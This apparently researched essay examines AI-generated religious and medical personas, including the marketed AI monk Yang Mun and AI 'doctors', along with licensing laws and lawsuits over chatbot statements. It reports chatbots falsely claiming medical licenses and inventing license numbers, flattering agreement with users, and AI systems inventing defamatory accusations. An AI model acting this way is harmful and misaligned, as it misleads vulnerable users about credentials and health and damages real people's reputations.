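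His earnings figures deserve some suspicion. He claimed $300,000 in profit within 90 days, but the dashboards he shared showed about $213,000 in revenue over three months. Profit can't exceed revenue, so either he had other income or he was exaggerating. A later post put his earnings at half a million dollars in six months. He also charged $799 an hour to teach others how to build AI characters that "print money," including AI rabbis, so he had a reason to make the business look lucrative. When Columbia News Service asked him for an interview, he quoted $700 for an hour's call. He declined after the reporter explained that the interview was for an article.

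Hani has publicly defended the project once, in reply to a commenter on X who called it deceptive. He said his team avoids "fake promises" and "crazy claims" and, unlike many other AI pages, doesn't manipulate people's emotions. Most of the advice is indeed mild, and worse pages exist. But after visiting the website a few times, Stagg began seeing an advertisement that seems clearly emotionally manipulative, in which Yang Mun told viewers to take a trembling heart or a tear as a sign that the 30-day journey was waiting for them.

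Some of the advice is less mild. During an interview for *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI — and millions are listening* (Anis, 2026), a story carried by America Magazine, the Buddhist teacher and AI scientist Nikki Mirghafori opens a Yang Mun video. In it, the monk tells people with back and hip pain to drink a mixture of coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for three days. "This is not Buddhist at all," she says. EBU Spotlight found no evidence that anyone with medical or spiritual qualifications was involved in the project.

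### What the robe vouches for

People trust a stranger in a monk's robe more than one in a T-shirt because they assume he has trained for years under a teacher who trained under another, in a chain that Buddhists call a lineage. They also assume he has taken vows within a community that can discipline him. Under the traditional monastic code, a monk who knowingly lies about his spiritual attainments loses his ordination. Most followers never check any of this, and they normally don't need to because other people already have.

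Yang Mun had no training and no community that could discipline him. Stagg looked for a lineage, a location or a verifiable history and found only videos and a course for sale. Venerable Juewei, who directs a center for Humanistic Buddhism in Australia, told Columbia News Service that her main concern was that "this is a lie," one that exploits people's need for simplicity and peace. She called the use of a monk's appearance completely inappropriate. Mirghafori objected to the robes as much as to the pain remedy, because dressing Yang Mun as a monk uses people's trust in monks to promote products.

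Yang Mun followed only one account on Instagram, which belonged to a group of real monks walking 2,300 miles from Texas to Washington for peace. Anyone who looked him up would have seen him associated with them.

Juewei also objects to the money, saying the Buddha's teachings are for practicing, not for selling. Many real teachers would fail that standard too. Stagg points out that religions have always had economies of some kind, and his complaint is narrower. Buddhist thought distinguishes craving from *chanda*, a wholesome desire such as the wish to be free of suffering, and he thinks Yang Mun's marketing uses *chanda* to make sales.

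He also thinks the misty mountains, golden Buddhas and solitary bald sage appeal to a Western habit of idealizing the East. Jianwei Xun's invented Hong Kong origins appealed to readers in a similar way, but they could at least judge Xun's arguments. A viewer who hears that resisting the moment causes suffering has much less to examine, and so is persuaded more by the speaker's apparent age and serenity.

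### Is good advice worse for having a false author?

Some followers say Yang Mun helped them. Joyeeta Nair, an academic counselor in Bengaluru who had lost her mother, heard him describe grief as a landscape one slowly learns to walk in. She decided to join his Inner Circle, a paid subscription for daily guidance. The next morning a friend told her he was AI-generated. She read the website's claim that he was human, realized it was false and subscribed anyway. She told The Federal that it still feels as if she has a wise teacher.

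Maria Wickersham, a therapist in Seattle with a brain injury and panic attacks, had already learned mindfulness from a real monk's course on a meditation app. She recognized its language in Yang Mun's videos and commented that he had taken the words right out of her brain. She felt betrayed when she learned that he was AI-generated, and told Columbia News Service that it would make her question whether she could trust anything.

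Two interviews and a lot of grateful comments show that disclosure affects followers differently, but not how many people felt better or for how long. If Nair is at all typical, Hani could have told people the truth and kept some of his customers. By telling them the opposite, he also got money from people who would have walked away if they had known, and Wickersham might have been one of them.

Janki Santoke, who teaches the Hindu philosophy of Vedanta, sees nothing inherently wrong with AI-generated spirituality. She says the best way to learn scripture is from a teacher and the next best is from a book, and she considers AI the modern version of a book. On this view, a true sentence about grief stays true whoever or whatever wrote it, which is reasonable. But a book doesn't normally come with a false claim about who wrote it, so her argument supports a chatbot openly presented as AI better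 than it supports Yang Mun.

Much of what Yang Mun offers is also comfort that would lose something if it were copied into a book. "I see how tired you are," he says in one video, but the clip went to millions of people and nobody saw any of them. The comfort depends on believing that an old man who has suffered too is speaking from experience, which is false even if every practical suggestion is sound. A viewer who has found the monk wise about grief may also believe him about hip pain, where a mistake could delay a visit to a doctor.

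Peter Hershock of the East-West Center in Honolulu warns against dismissing the audience. He thinks the account's popularity reflects a real need, especially among young people, for confidential advice from someone who doesn't judge them. Prerecorded videos meet that need rather poorly, since viewers can only ask Yang Mun for guidance in public comments.

### What "AI info" told viewers

Some of Yang Mun's videos had a small label reading "AI info." Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, said on a help page in spring 2026 that a post gets this label when its systems detect a signal left in the file by an AI tool, or when the person uploading the post adds it. If the signal shows only that AI modified the content, the information appears in a menu instead of on the post. Meta required labels on photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, which would cover all of Yang Mun's talks,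 and said it might penalize people who left them out. It also acknowledged that not all AI content contains the information needed to identify it.

Advertisements follow separate rules. Meta says the tag sometimes appears next to the word "Sponsored," and minor changes such as resizing don't need one. New York now requires a more conspicuous disclosure than this tag in advertisements for the monk's courses.

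The tag doesn't show whether the person in the video exists or identify an operator. EBU Spotlight notes that a genuine video retouched with AI may carry the same tag. A follower who noticed the tag and then visited the website would have found an innocent explanation, that AI was only improving or translating the old man's voice.

Few people look further anyway. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that the tag appeared on Instagram users' screens more than 1 trillion times over 29 days in October 2024. Users clicked on it or otherwise interacted with it a little over 60 million times, or roughly once for every 17,000 appearances. Some people surely read the two words and understood them without clicking, but explanations behind a tag probably won't reach many viewers.

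Instagram has since moved toward labeling the account instead of the post. It first offered a voluntary "AI creator" label, which, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label*, does not affect how the platform recommends an account's posts. Bell (2026) reports in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* that Instagram announced a stricter version on August 31, 2026. The label would become "AI-generated profile," and accounts that feature an AI-generated person without it would lose reach. According to Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*, this was the first time the platform had tied recommendations to disclosing whether the person on a profile was AI-generated.

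Meta tightened its labeling rules again on December 2. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that realistic AI-generated images now also need a label, and that Meta will no longer recommend an account to new people if it repeatedly leaves labels off. Facebook pages built around an AI-generated person will carry the words "AI-generated Page." Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce these rules well, given how much unlabeled material is already on its platforms.

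These rules suit Yang Mun's case much better than the old tag, because "AI-generated profile" contradicts a website that describes him as a real person. If the account left the label off and Instagram noticed, strangers would have a harder time finding it. But the account would keep its shop and its existing followers, and even a correct label wouldn't let those followers know who Shalev Hani is.

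YouTube labels realistic AI content where viewers are more likely to see it, directly below the player or, in short videos, on top of the picture. Creators must disclose such content, and since May 2026 YouTube has also been introducing automatic detection. TikTok likewise requires creators to label realistic AI-generated video and audio, and it automatically labels some files whose metadata reveals their origin. All three companies allow an AI monk as long as he is labeled, but the labels only describe how the video was made and don't address whether the speaker is entitled to present himself as a monk.

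### What happened to the accounts

No platform is known to have removed Yang Mun. At the end of August 2026, his main Instagram account still had more than 2.5 million followers, according to America Magazine, and Mirghafori couldn't find any disclosure on the page that he was artificial.

Meta removed Rabbi Goldman, an AI-generated Orthodox rabbi with more than 1.5 million Instagram followers, from its platforms. The account promised to tell followers why Jews are rich and sold a $9 guide called "How to Make and Invest Money Like the Jews." Mois Navon, a real Orthodox rabbi and an engineer, called the character "a deep fake for antisemitism." The antisemitism is the most likely reason for the removal, since Yang Mun also impersonated clergy and was not removed.

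Removing one character didn't solve the problem either. *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at the Nexus Project opened a new Instagram account and searched for "synagogue." The first result, a video with more than a million views, showed an AI rabbi welcoming the Antichrist.

### AI clergy with a known sponsor

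The website Catholic Answers openly presented Father Justin as an AI when it introduced him in April 2024. He was a 3D character who looked and spoke like a priest and answered questions about the faith. In at least one conversation, he heard a user's confession and responded with what sounded like absolution, the forgiveness of sins that only a priest can give in Catholic teaching. After criticism, Catholic Answers dropped the title "Father" within days and acknowledged that it hadn't expected people to ask a chatbot for absolution.

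The character was openly an AI, so a label wouldn't have prevented this. The priestly title and dress invited people to treat the software as clergy, and removing the title addressed that directly. The change came quickly because critics knew which organization to criticize, and it cared what Catholics thought of it.

Several living teachers have authorized chatbots based on their work. Jaggi Vasudev, the Indian guru known as Sadhguru, has an app that answers questions using a database of his teachings, and the self-help author Deepak Chopra offers a "Digital Deepak," according to ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026). Shaykh AI, based on the Sufi teacher Nurjan Mirahmadi, tells users if they ask that it is neither a human nor a spiritual authority.

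| Persona | Presented as AI? | Who could receive a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Yang Mun | Tags on some videos; the website denied it | Shalev Hani, according to reporters, who declined to discuss the character |
| Phra Maha AI, a virtual monk in Thailand | Yes | Four creators who withheld their identities |
| Justin, formerly Father Justin | Yes | Catholic Answers |
| Shaykh AI | Yes, when asked | The organization around Mirahmadi |
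| Digital Deepak | Yes | Deepak Chopra |

The Thai monk shows that an operator can disclose that a persona is AI-generated and still remain anonymous. Bangkok Post's *Virtual virtue* reports that his makers, who work in computer graphics, wanted to reach young people at a time when the news was full of stories about monks misbehaving. They kept their identities private for personal reasons.

An authorized chatbot can still misquote its teacher, but it can make its answers easy to check. Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk in New York, tested a system that a University of Texas project had trained on more than 1,000 hours of his lectures. It could point him to the video and the moment when he had said something, which he found "very difficult to dispute." He still hesitates to call such a system a guru, because a guru is supposed to know the teaching and to have lived it.

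Human gurus can give bad advice. When Kripa Vaidyanathan's niece died in a car crash, a prominent guru told the grieving mother that karma was the cause. The family found ChatGPT kinder. But chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is pleasant in grief and less useful when someone needs correcting. Basing a chatbot on scripture doesn't remove that weakness. A language model writes the advice that avatars of the god Krishna give on GitaGPT, a free chatbot, though Vikas Sahu, who runs it, asks how Krishna could steer anyone wrong. Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, says that scripture needs a community to interpret it.

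People may be least critical of AI in religious settings. Dazed cites a 2023 study in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept recommendations from an AI. The finding concerns systems people know to be AI, so it applies more to GitaGPT than to Yang Mun, whose followers mostly thought they were listening to a man.

### What religious bodies have said

Religious institutions have mainly tried to protect their own leaders from imitation. The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee, which manages Sikh places of worship in northern India, said it would meet AI companies to stop misleading and sacrilegious content. The trust of the Siddharoodha Math, a Hindu monastery, asked devotees not to use photographs of its spiritual leaders to make AI content. Pope Leo XIV told his biographer in 2025 that he had refused to authorize an AI version of himself that would have given virtual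 audiences.

Jogyesa, a Buddhist temple in Seoul, welcomed a humanoid robot named Gabi on May 6, 2026. The robot, 130 centimeters tall and dressed in a monk's robe, stood before a senior monk and answered yes when asked whether it would take refuge in the Buddha's teaching, according to 정 (2026), in *[기고] 종교는 AI를 어디까지 허용할 것인가?*. That answer means no more than the "Yes" GPT-3 gave when Osmanovic Thunström asked it to consent to publication. But everyone present could see that Gabi was a robot, and people can ask the temple why it dressed Gabi in a monk's robe.

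None of this guidance covers a monk invented by a marketer. Yang Mun isn't modeled on a particular teacher, so no teacher can complain of being impersonated. He has no monastery whose abbot could expel him, and Buddhism has no central authority that could rule on whether he may wear a monk's robe. Juewei and Mirghafori could only warn people, and their audience is far smaller than his.

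## AI personas that claim to be doctors or therapists

Medicine and psychotherapy have authorities that license practitioners, discipline them and can act against people who use the titles without a license. No such authority could forbid a marketer to dress an AI character as a monk. But an AI persona has no license to revoke, so the authorities must find a person or company to act against. In one German case the person behind the persona was a real doctor, but its followers didn't know his name.

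### The doctor behind "Dr. Kim Bado"

In March 2026, the German public broadcaster NDR and Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported on a network of accounts called Vitality Sphere and Vitalitysphere360. The accounts had gained millions of followers and tens of millions of views on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube with AI-generated health videos. In one, a piece of broccoli with human features shadowboxes while a narrator calls broccoli the best vegetable to fight cancer.

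The accounts credited the advice to Dr. Kim Bado, a "Surgeon & Health expert." Facebook had verified the page, which advertised "science-based tips & natural remedies." The doctor's name also appeared on more than half a dozen books, including *Healing your Body with Tea* and *Reverse Type 2 Diabetes Naturally*. The diabetes book's sales description called it a "doctor-approved roadmap" to health.

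The doctor who approved it seems to have written it himself. According to Indicator, Hakim Bahdo, head of obstetrics and gynecology at a hospital in Saarland, runs the accounts and the website. The pseudonym is his name with three letters removed.

Some of the advice has a basis. Type 2 diabetes can go into remission, usually after a large weight loss, though patients who try this need a doctor to adjust their medication. Many of the videos ended with the line "If nature didn't make it, don't take it," which is harder to defend. People with type 2 diabetes who took it literally would give up metformin, usually the first drug doctors prescribe for the disease. The rule would also exclude much of what maternity wards use.

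Most of the personas in the earlier cases claimed an authority that nobody behind them had. Bahdo had earned the title of doctor, and a gynecologist who operates can fairly be called a surgeon, although the word doesn't imply expertise in diabetes. But he withheld his name, so a viewer who stopped taking a drug because of a video could not have checked his title or specialty, called his hospital or complained to the medical chamber that supervises him.

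Doctors may have good reasons to use a pen name, such as keeping patients out of their private lives, and for a novel those reasons would be enough. But a medical degree reassures readers largely because a doctor who gives dangerous advice can lose the right to practice, and a pseudonym removes that risk as long as the doctor isn't identified. Because his degree equipped him to judge the scripts, Bahdo should also have been a better editor than most operators of such accounts, which makes the broccoli video harder to excuse.

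One expert told Indicator that Bahdo's online activity pushed the limits of the German professional code for doctors. Schulenburg and Eibl discuss such conduct in general in a piece for the medical chamber of North Rhine, where Schulenburg is legal counsel. They hold that a licensed doctor who appears on social media under the professional title and advertises products or companies is making improper commercial use of the profession's standing. Health recommendations must also agree with established science. It is less clear how this applies to a doctor's own books, since many German doctors legally publish health guides. Still, Bahdo's chamber can ask him to explain himself now that reporters have named him.

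### White coats with nobody inside

Usually no real doctor is behind the persona. By January 2026, Indicator had identified more than two dozen accounts that featured synthetic medical professionals and had over 8.5 million followers combined. One character, Dr. Valentine, wears surgical scrubs and recommends hydrogen peroxide to more than 1.3 million people. Margot Burnell, president of the Canadian Medical Association, called the claims "misleading and disturbing." Coffman, a relative of one follower, tried to argue about the peroxide and received a text that read "this is a doctor and you're not."

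*From Doctors to Healers* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es, covers 232 Facebook accounts in English and Spanish that share supposed health advice and have more than 81.5 million followers. About 36% of the accounts posted videos of AI-generated characters posing as doctors. All 29 Spanish-language profiles with such characters published misinformation about illnesses, and more than 41% of them published misinformation about cancer.

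Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) describes a "doctor" named Huang, who says in a video with more than 49 million views that coconut water, olive oil and lemon juice can dissolve kidney stones in three days. Yang Mun recommended almost the same drink for back and hip pain. Neither character could have learned the recipe from a patient or from scripture. It apparently circulates among such accounts, which attach it to different ailments and personas.

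The accounts make money much as Vitality Sphere did. Maldita.es (2026) analyzed about 250 AI health accounts on Instagram and found that 56.4% sent users to other websites, mainly Amazon, to buy supplements, while 30.8% promoted books or similar products. Many profiles carried the standard American notice that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated the claims and that the product is not meant to treat any disease. The notice contradicts the sales pitch, and even with it the claims would be illegal in Spain, where sellers may not attribute any therapeutic effect to a supplement.

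Other operators impersonate real experts. Full Fact's *Revealed* describes AI-generated videos in which Professor David Taylor-Robinson appeared to promote a product for menopause, a subject in which he has no expertise. His university reported the videos to TikTok, which at first found no violation. The videos attached his name and reputation to advice he had never given, which put him in the opposite position to Bahdo.

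Platforms have enforced their rules unevenly. In the week of the Bahdo story, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Briefing* on another group of AI-generated Instagram influencers, who used fake photographs with celebrities to attract customers for adult content. For an earlier story, Silverman had flagged accounts with such pictures to Meta, which removed them but left up many other synthetic influencers without an AI label. When he sent Meta ten more, it said it would review them, but nine were still online when the briefing came out. Posing as a doctor is at least as good a reason to act against an account as faking a photograph with a celebrity.

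### Chatbots that claim a license

Unlike a video, a chatbot can answer questions about its medical training, and it may invent the answers. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and allied organizations asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to investigate "therapist" characters on Character.AI, a role-playing site, and on Meta's AI Studio, where users can build their own characters. The federation had created a test character on Meta's service and specified that it was not licensed, but the character still claimed to have a license in North Carolina. Two months later Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI were deceptively marketing chatbots as mental health tools.

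Pennsylvania went further and sued. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1, describes how a state investigator opened a free account on Character.AI and searched for "psychiatry." He picked one of the many results, Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He said he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment.

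The investigator asked the character, Emilie, whether it could assess him for medication, and it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed a degree from Imperial College London and seven years of practice. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave an invalid license number. Emilie had taken part in about 45,500 interactions by mid-April, though that figure doesn't show how many users heard the claim about a license or believed it.

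The problem extends beyond one company. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes a reporter's test of doctor characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. All five gave a false Pennsylvania license number when prompted. On some of the sites the reporter had to write the doctor's description himself, which makes the false numbers less surprising, because a character built to play a doctor will naturally stay in the role.

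Since 2025, Character.AI has answered such complaints by saying that users create the characters, that the characters are fictional and meant for entertainment, and that it uses a notice in every chat to tell people to treat what a character says as fiction. It says that when a character's name includes a word like "therapist" or "doctor," it adds a warning not to rely on the character for professional advice. Meta says it labels its AI characters and tells users that the responses don't come from people.

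This argument has some merit. "You are her patient" reads like a stage direction, and plenty of people enjoy playing a scene with a psychiatrist without wanting treatment. A law that banned fictional doctors would be absurd. But a chatbot character can ask users about their own symptoms, which a doctor in a television drama can't do. The investigator also asked about credentials, as a cautious patient should, and the character's answer contradicted the notice. A person who is depressed and half believes the character may well trust that specific answer over the general warning. Companies could keep the fiction and still make every character step out of its role when someone asks about credentials.

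Pennsylvania sued under its Medical Practice Act, which forbids practicing medicine, or offering to, without a license. The state wants a court order to stop the conduct and does not have to show that anyone was harmed. The case is difficult for the state because a user wrote Emilie's description and software produced her answers. The court must therefore decide whether Character.AI itself "practices medicine" by letting the character hold itself out as a doctor. Ruttenberg (2026), in *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, hopes every state will bring such a case.

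Private plaintiffs are trying a similar argument against OpenAI. One suit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, accuses the company of practicing medicine without a license. Another, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, alleges that the chatbot broke California law when it advised a man on mental health treatment. Both suits concern advice ChatGPT gave under its own name. If the plaintiffs win, a developer could be liable even if its chatbot never claimed to be a doctor.

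### How title laws reach a persona

Some laws on the health professions reserve a title, so that only licensed people may call themselves physicians. Others reserve the work, so that an unlicensed person may not treat patients under any title. Lawmakers wrote both kinds with human impostors in mind. California and Illinois have now adapted such laws to AI, while Germany relies on an older criminal provision.

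| Rule | Who is liable | Who enforces it | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 489, in force since January 2026 | Whoever develops or deploys the AI system | The licensing board for the profession concerned, or another enforcement agency | Words in an AI system's advertising or output that falsely imply a health care license, or a licensed human behind the advice |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy, in force since August 2025 | Any person or company that offers the therapy, and licensed therapists who misuse AI | The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation | Offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it; letting AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients |
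| Section 132a of Germany's Criminal Code | The person who uses the title without authority | Prosecutors and criminal courts, with a fine or up to a year in prison | Unauthorized use of academic degrees and of titles such as physician or psychotherapist |

AB 489 closely fits the Emilie case. It makes California's existing rules on professional titles enforceable against the company behind an AI system, so a licensing board doesn't have to argue about whether software can practice medicine. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so violations could add up quickly for a popular character. Character.AI could still reply that an obviously fictional psychiatrist doesn't imply a real license, but that reply is weaker because Emilie supplied a license number.

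The law applies less clearly to Dr. Huang. It covers the advertising and functions of an AI system, and a finished video on Instagram is arguably neither, even if AI generated all of it. His operator might still be breaking California's older rules on using the title "doctor," but a board would first have to find the operator, who could be in another country.

A chatbot that says plainly "I am an AI and have no license" would probably comply with California's AB 489, but in Illinois it may not offer therapy at all, however well it is labeled. Licensed therapists in Illinois may use AI for scheduling and notes but can't hand the conversation over to it. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois along with Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These bans protect people from bad therapy, but they also take away an option from those who can't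 afford or find a human therapist. A company can avoid much of the Illinois law by calling its product something other than therapy.

Laws that protect professional titles are easiest to apply when a human being claims the title. Heute's *Influencerin warb für Fake-Medizin* (2026) reports that prosecutors are examining whether an influencer who promoted an invented medical product called herself a physician without being licensed. A German operator of an avatar could argue that he never claimed the title for himself. Bahdo would have a stronger defense against a charge under Section 132a because he is a doctor. The professional code matters more for him, but it would not apply to a marketer who invented a Dr. Bado from nothing.

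### Healer, coach, wellness teacher

An operator can avoid most of these rules by choosing an unprotected title. In most places, "coach," "wellness teacher" and "healer" are all unprotected. Germany is partly an exception, because people who practice medicine without being doctors need a permit as a *Heilpraktiker* (alternative practitioner). But the Constitutional Court held in 2004 that a spiritual healer who lays on hands doesn't need one.

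The Illinois law leaves the same loophole. It exempts peer support, self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, and faith-based counseling by religious leaders. An AI monk is not a religious leader, but a prerecorded "healing journey" could pass as self-help. Dr. Huang's operator could therefore replace the doctor with a monk, keep the recipe and the audience, and have much less to fear from a medical board. Nearly two-thirds of the Facebook accounts that Maldita.es counted already operated without an AI-generated doctor.

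Advertising law still applies to products sold through these personas, so the seller needs evidence for a health claim whatever title the persona uses. Unlicensed people can also break the law by diagnosing or treating individual patients. But general advice to millions of strangers rarely counts as treatment, and regulators who rely on advertising law have to pursue one claim at a time.

Legislators could hardly reserve every word that suggests wisdom about health, and trying would hurt many honest yoga teachers. California has had a more modest rule since 2003. Unlicensed practitioners of alternative medicine may offer many services if they first tell clients in writing that they aren't licensed physicians and describe their education, training and experience. A similar rule for AI personas would still allow the word "healer", but the operator of a character like Yang Mun would have to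 disclose what training the character has.

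## Air Canada's chatbot and the defence that the AI speaks for itself

An operator who avoids the word "doctor" can still face an ordinary lawsuit from anyone harmed by a persona's false statement. The operator might argue that it isn't responsible because the AI made the statement. The best-known version of this argument comes from a dispute over an Air Canada refund of less than $1,000.

### A refund for a bereavement fare

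Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could still get the lower fare if they applied "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued." But the page linked in the reply excluded claims made after travel.

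Moffatt booked flights there and back, applied within a week and spent months asking for the money. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still didn't pay the refund. Without a lawyer, Moffatt took a claim for 880 Canadian dollars to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

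Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The famous version of the argument is a paraphrase by Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal. He wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions," which he called "a remarkable submission." The defense would be strange even if the chatbot were a person, since companies are normally liable for what their employees tell customers at work. Rivers rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

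Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Rivers found that Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada objected that the right answer was on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another. He accepted that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the reply and would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

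He awarded Moffatt $650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees, bringing the total to $812.02. The decision contains two addition errors. The tickets cost a total of $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the reduced fare to Toronto would have come to $464.23 with taxes and charges, not $474.23. Moffatt therefore seems to have received $20 too little.

### How far the decision reaches

The tribunal's decisions don't bind any court. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the Air Canada ruling "a low-level decision" that analyzed the problem "only rather superficially." Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers the ruling a milestone but also an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with automated tools that people had programmed in advance.

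Air Canada also argued its case badly. It relied on contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, and it provided no information about the chatbot. The decision doesn't settle whether another company could avoid liability if it put a prominent warning beside its chatbot and produced terms that limit its liability.

The ruling depends heavily on Moffatt having been a paying customer who used the company's own website. People who bought Yang Mun's healing program are in a similar position, because they paid his shop. The millions who only watched his videos paid nothing, so they would need another basis for a duty of care.

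### False statements about strangers

Defamation law protects people who have had no dealings with the publisher. In the United States, a plaintiff must generally show that the publisher communicated a false and damaging statement of fact to someone else and was at fault. For a private person, fault usually means negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice," meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

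In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the developer won. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT could not open the link he gave it, but after several attempts it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the group. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the lawsuit contained no such accusation.

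In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds set out in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). First, Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. Second, Walters had no evidence of what a careful AI company would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent things, but the court replied that accepting this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. Third, Walters admitted that the false statement had not damaged him.

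Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to settle much. He also points out that a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard a court would use to judge its care. The ruling on reliance may not last. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects that as people come to trust AI output more, it will become harder to argue that reasonable users don't take it as fact. The ruling would also be hard to apply to a persona's readers, who may have seen no warning and may not know that an AI wrote the text.

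Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has evidence of lost business. Customers canceled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No government had ever sued it. Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its search results. One lost contract was worth $150,000, and the company puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million.

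The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls Wolf River's suit against Google considerably stronger than earlier ones, partly because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the suit back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had moved it to federal court too late. No court seems to have ruled yet on fault or reliance.

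Two public figures have also persuaded judges to let their cases against Google continue. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including claims that he had a criminal record and that women had accused him of sexual assault. In July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). She distinguished it from Walters's case, which the Georgia court had decided only after seeing the evidence. Delaware law doesn't require proof that anyone believed the statements. She left the effect of Google's disclaimers to be decided later.

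To win, Starbuck must show that the people at Google responsible for the output acted with actual malice. This is hard to show for AI text because no employee wrote the sentences. His best evidence may be that he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the 22 statements appeared, which makes it harder for Google to excuse them as errors nobody could have predicted.

Starbuck also relies on the AI's output about itself. According to his complaint, Google's AI generated text stating that it had given 2,843,917 users false statements about him and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that he couldn't claim the AI habitually produces falsehoods and then rely on its output as evidence. The judge let the allegations stand for now because she had to accept anything possible at this stage. Google's own records would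 be much better evidence of both the number of users and the bias.

James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became a television series, is suing Google over AI Overviews that described him as serving a life sentence for murder. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his new complaint, filed on October 14, lists more false statements, some as late as September 28, more than a year after he first complained. Google had argued that AI Overviews were not statements of fact, because a disclaimer warned that AI "may include mistakes."

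On May 28, 2026, a Munich court rejected a similar argument and held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google had argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the judges called an overview "a self-contained statement" that gave readers no sign it was unreliable. Rivers had reasoned similarly about Air Canada's link. Google said it would appeal. None of the four American plaintiffs has yet won damages.

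### Does Section 230 cover AI text?

American platforms have a defense that Air Canada couldn't use. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider." If someone defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the author of the post but not Meta. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If the platform's own AI wrote the text, it is hard to argue that someone else provided it.

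Chris Cox, who coauthored Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it doesn't protect AI companies in this situation, according to Reason. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court argument, though his remark was not a ruling.

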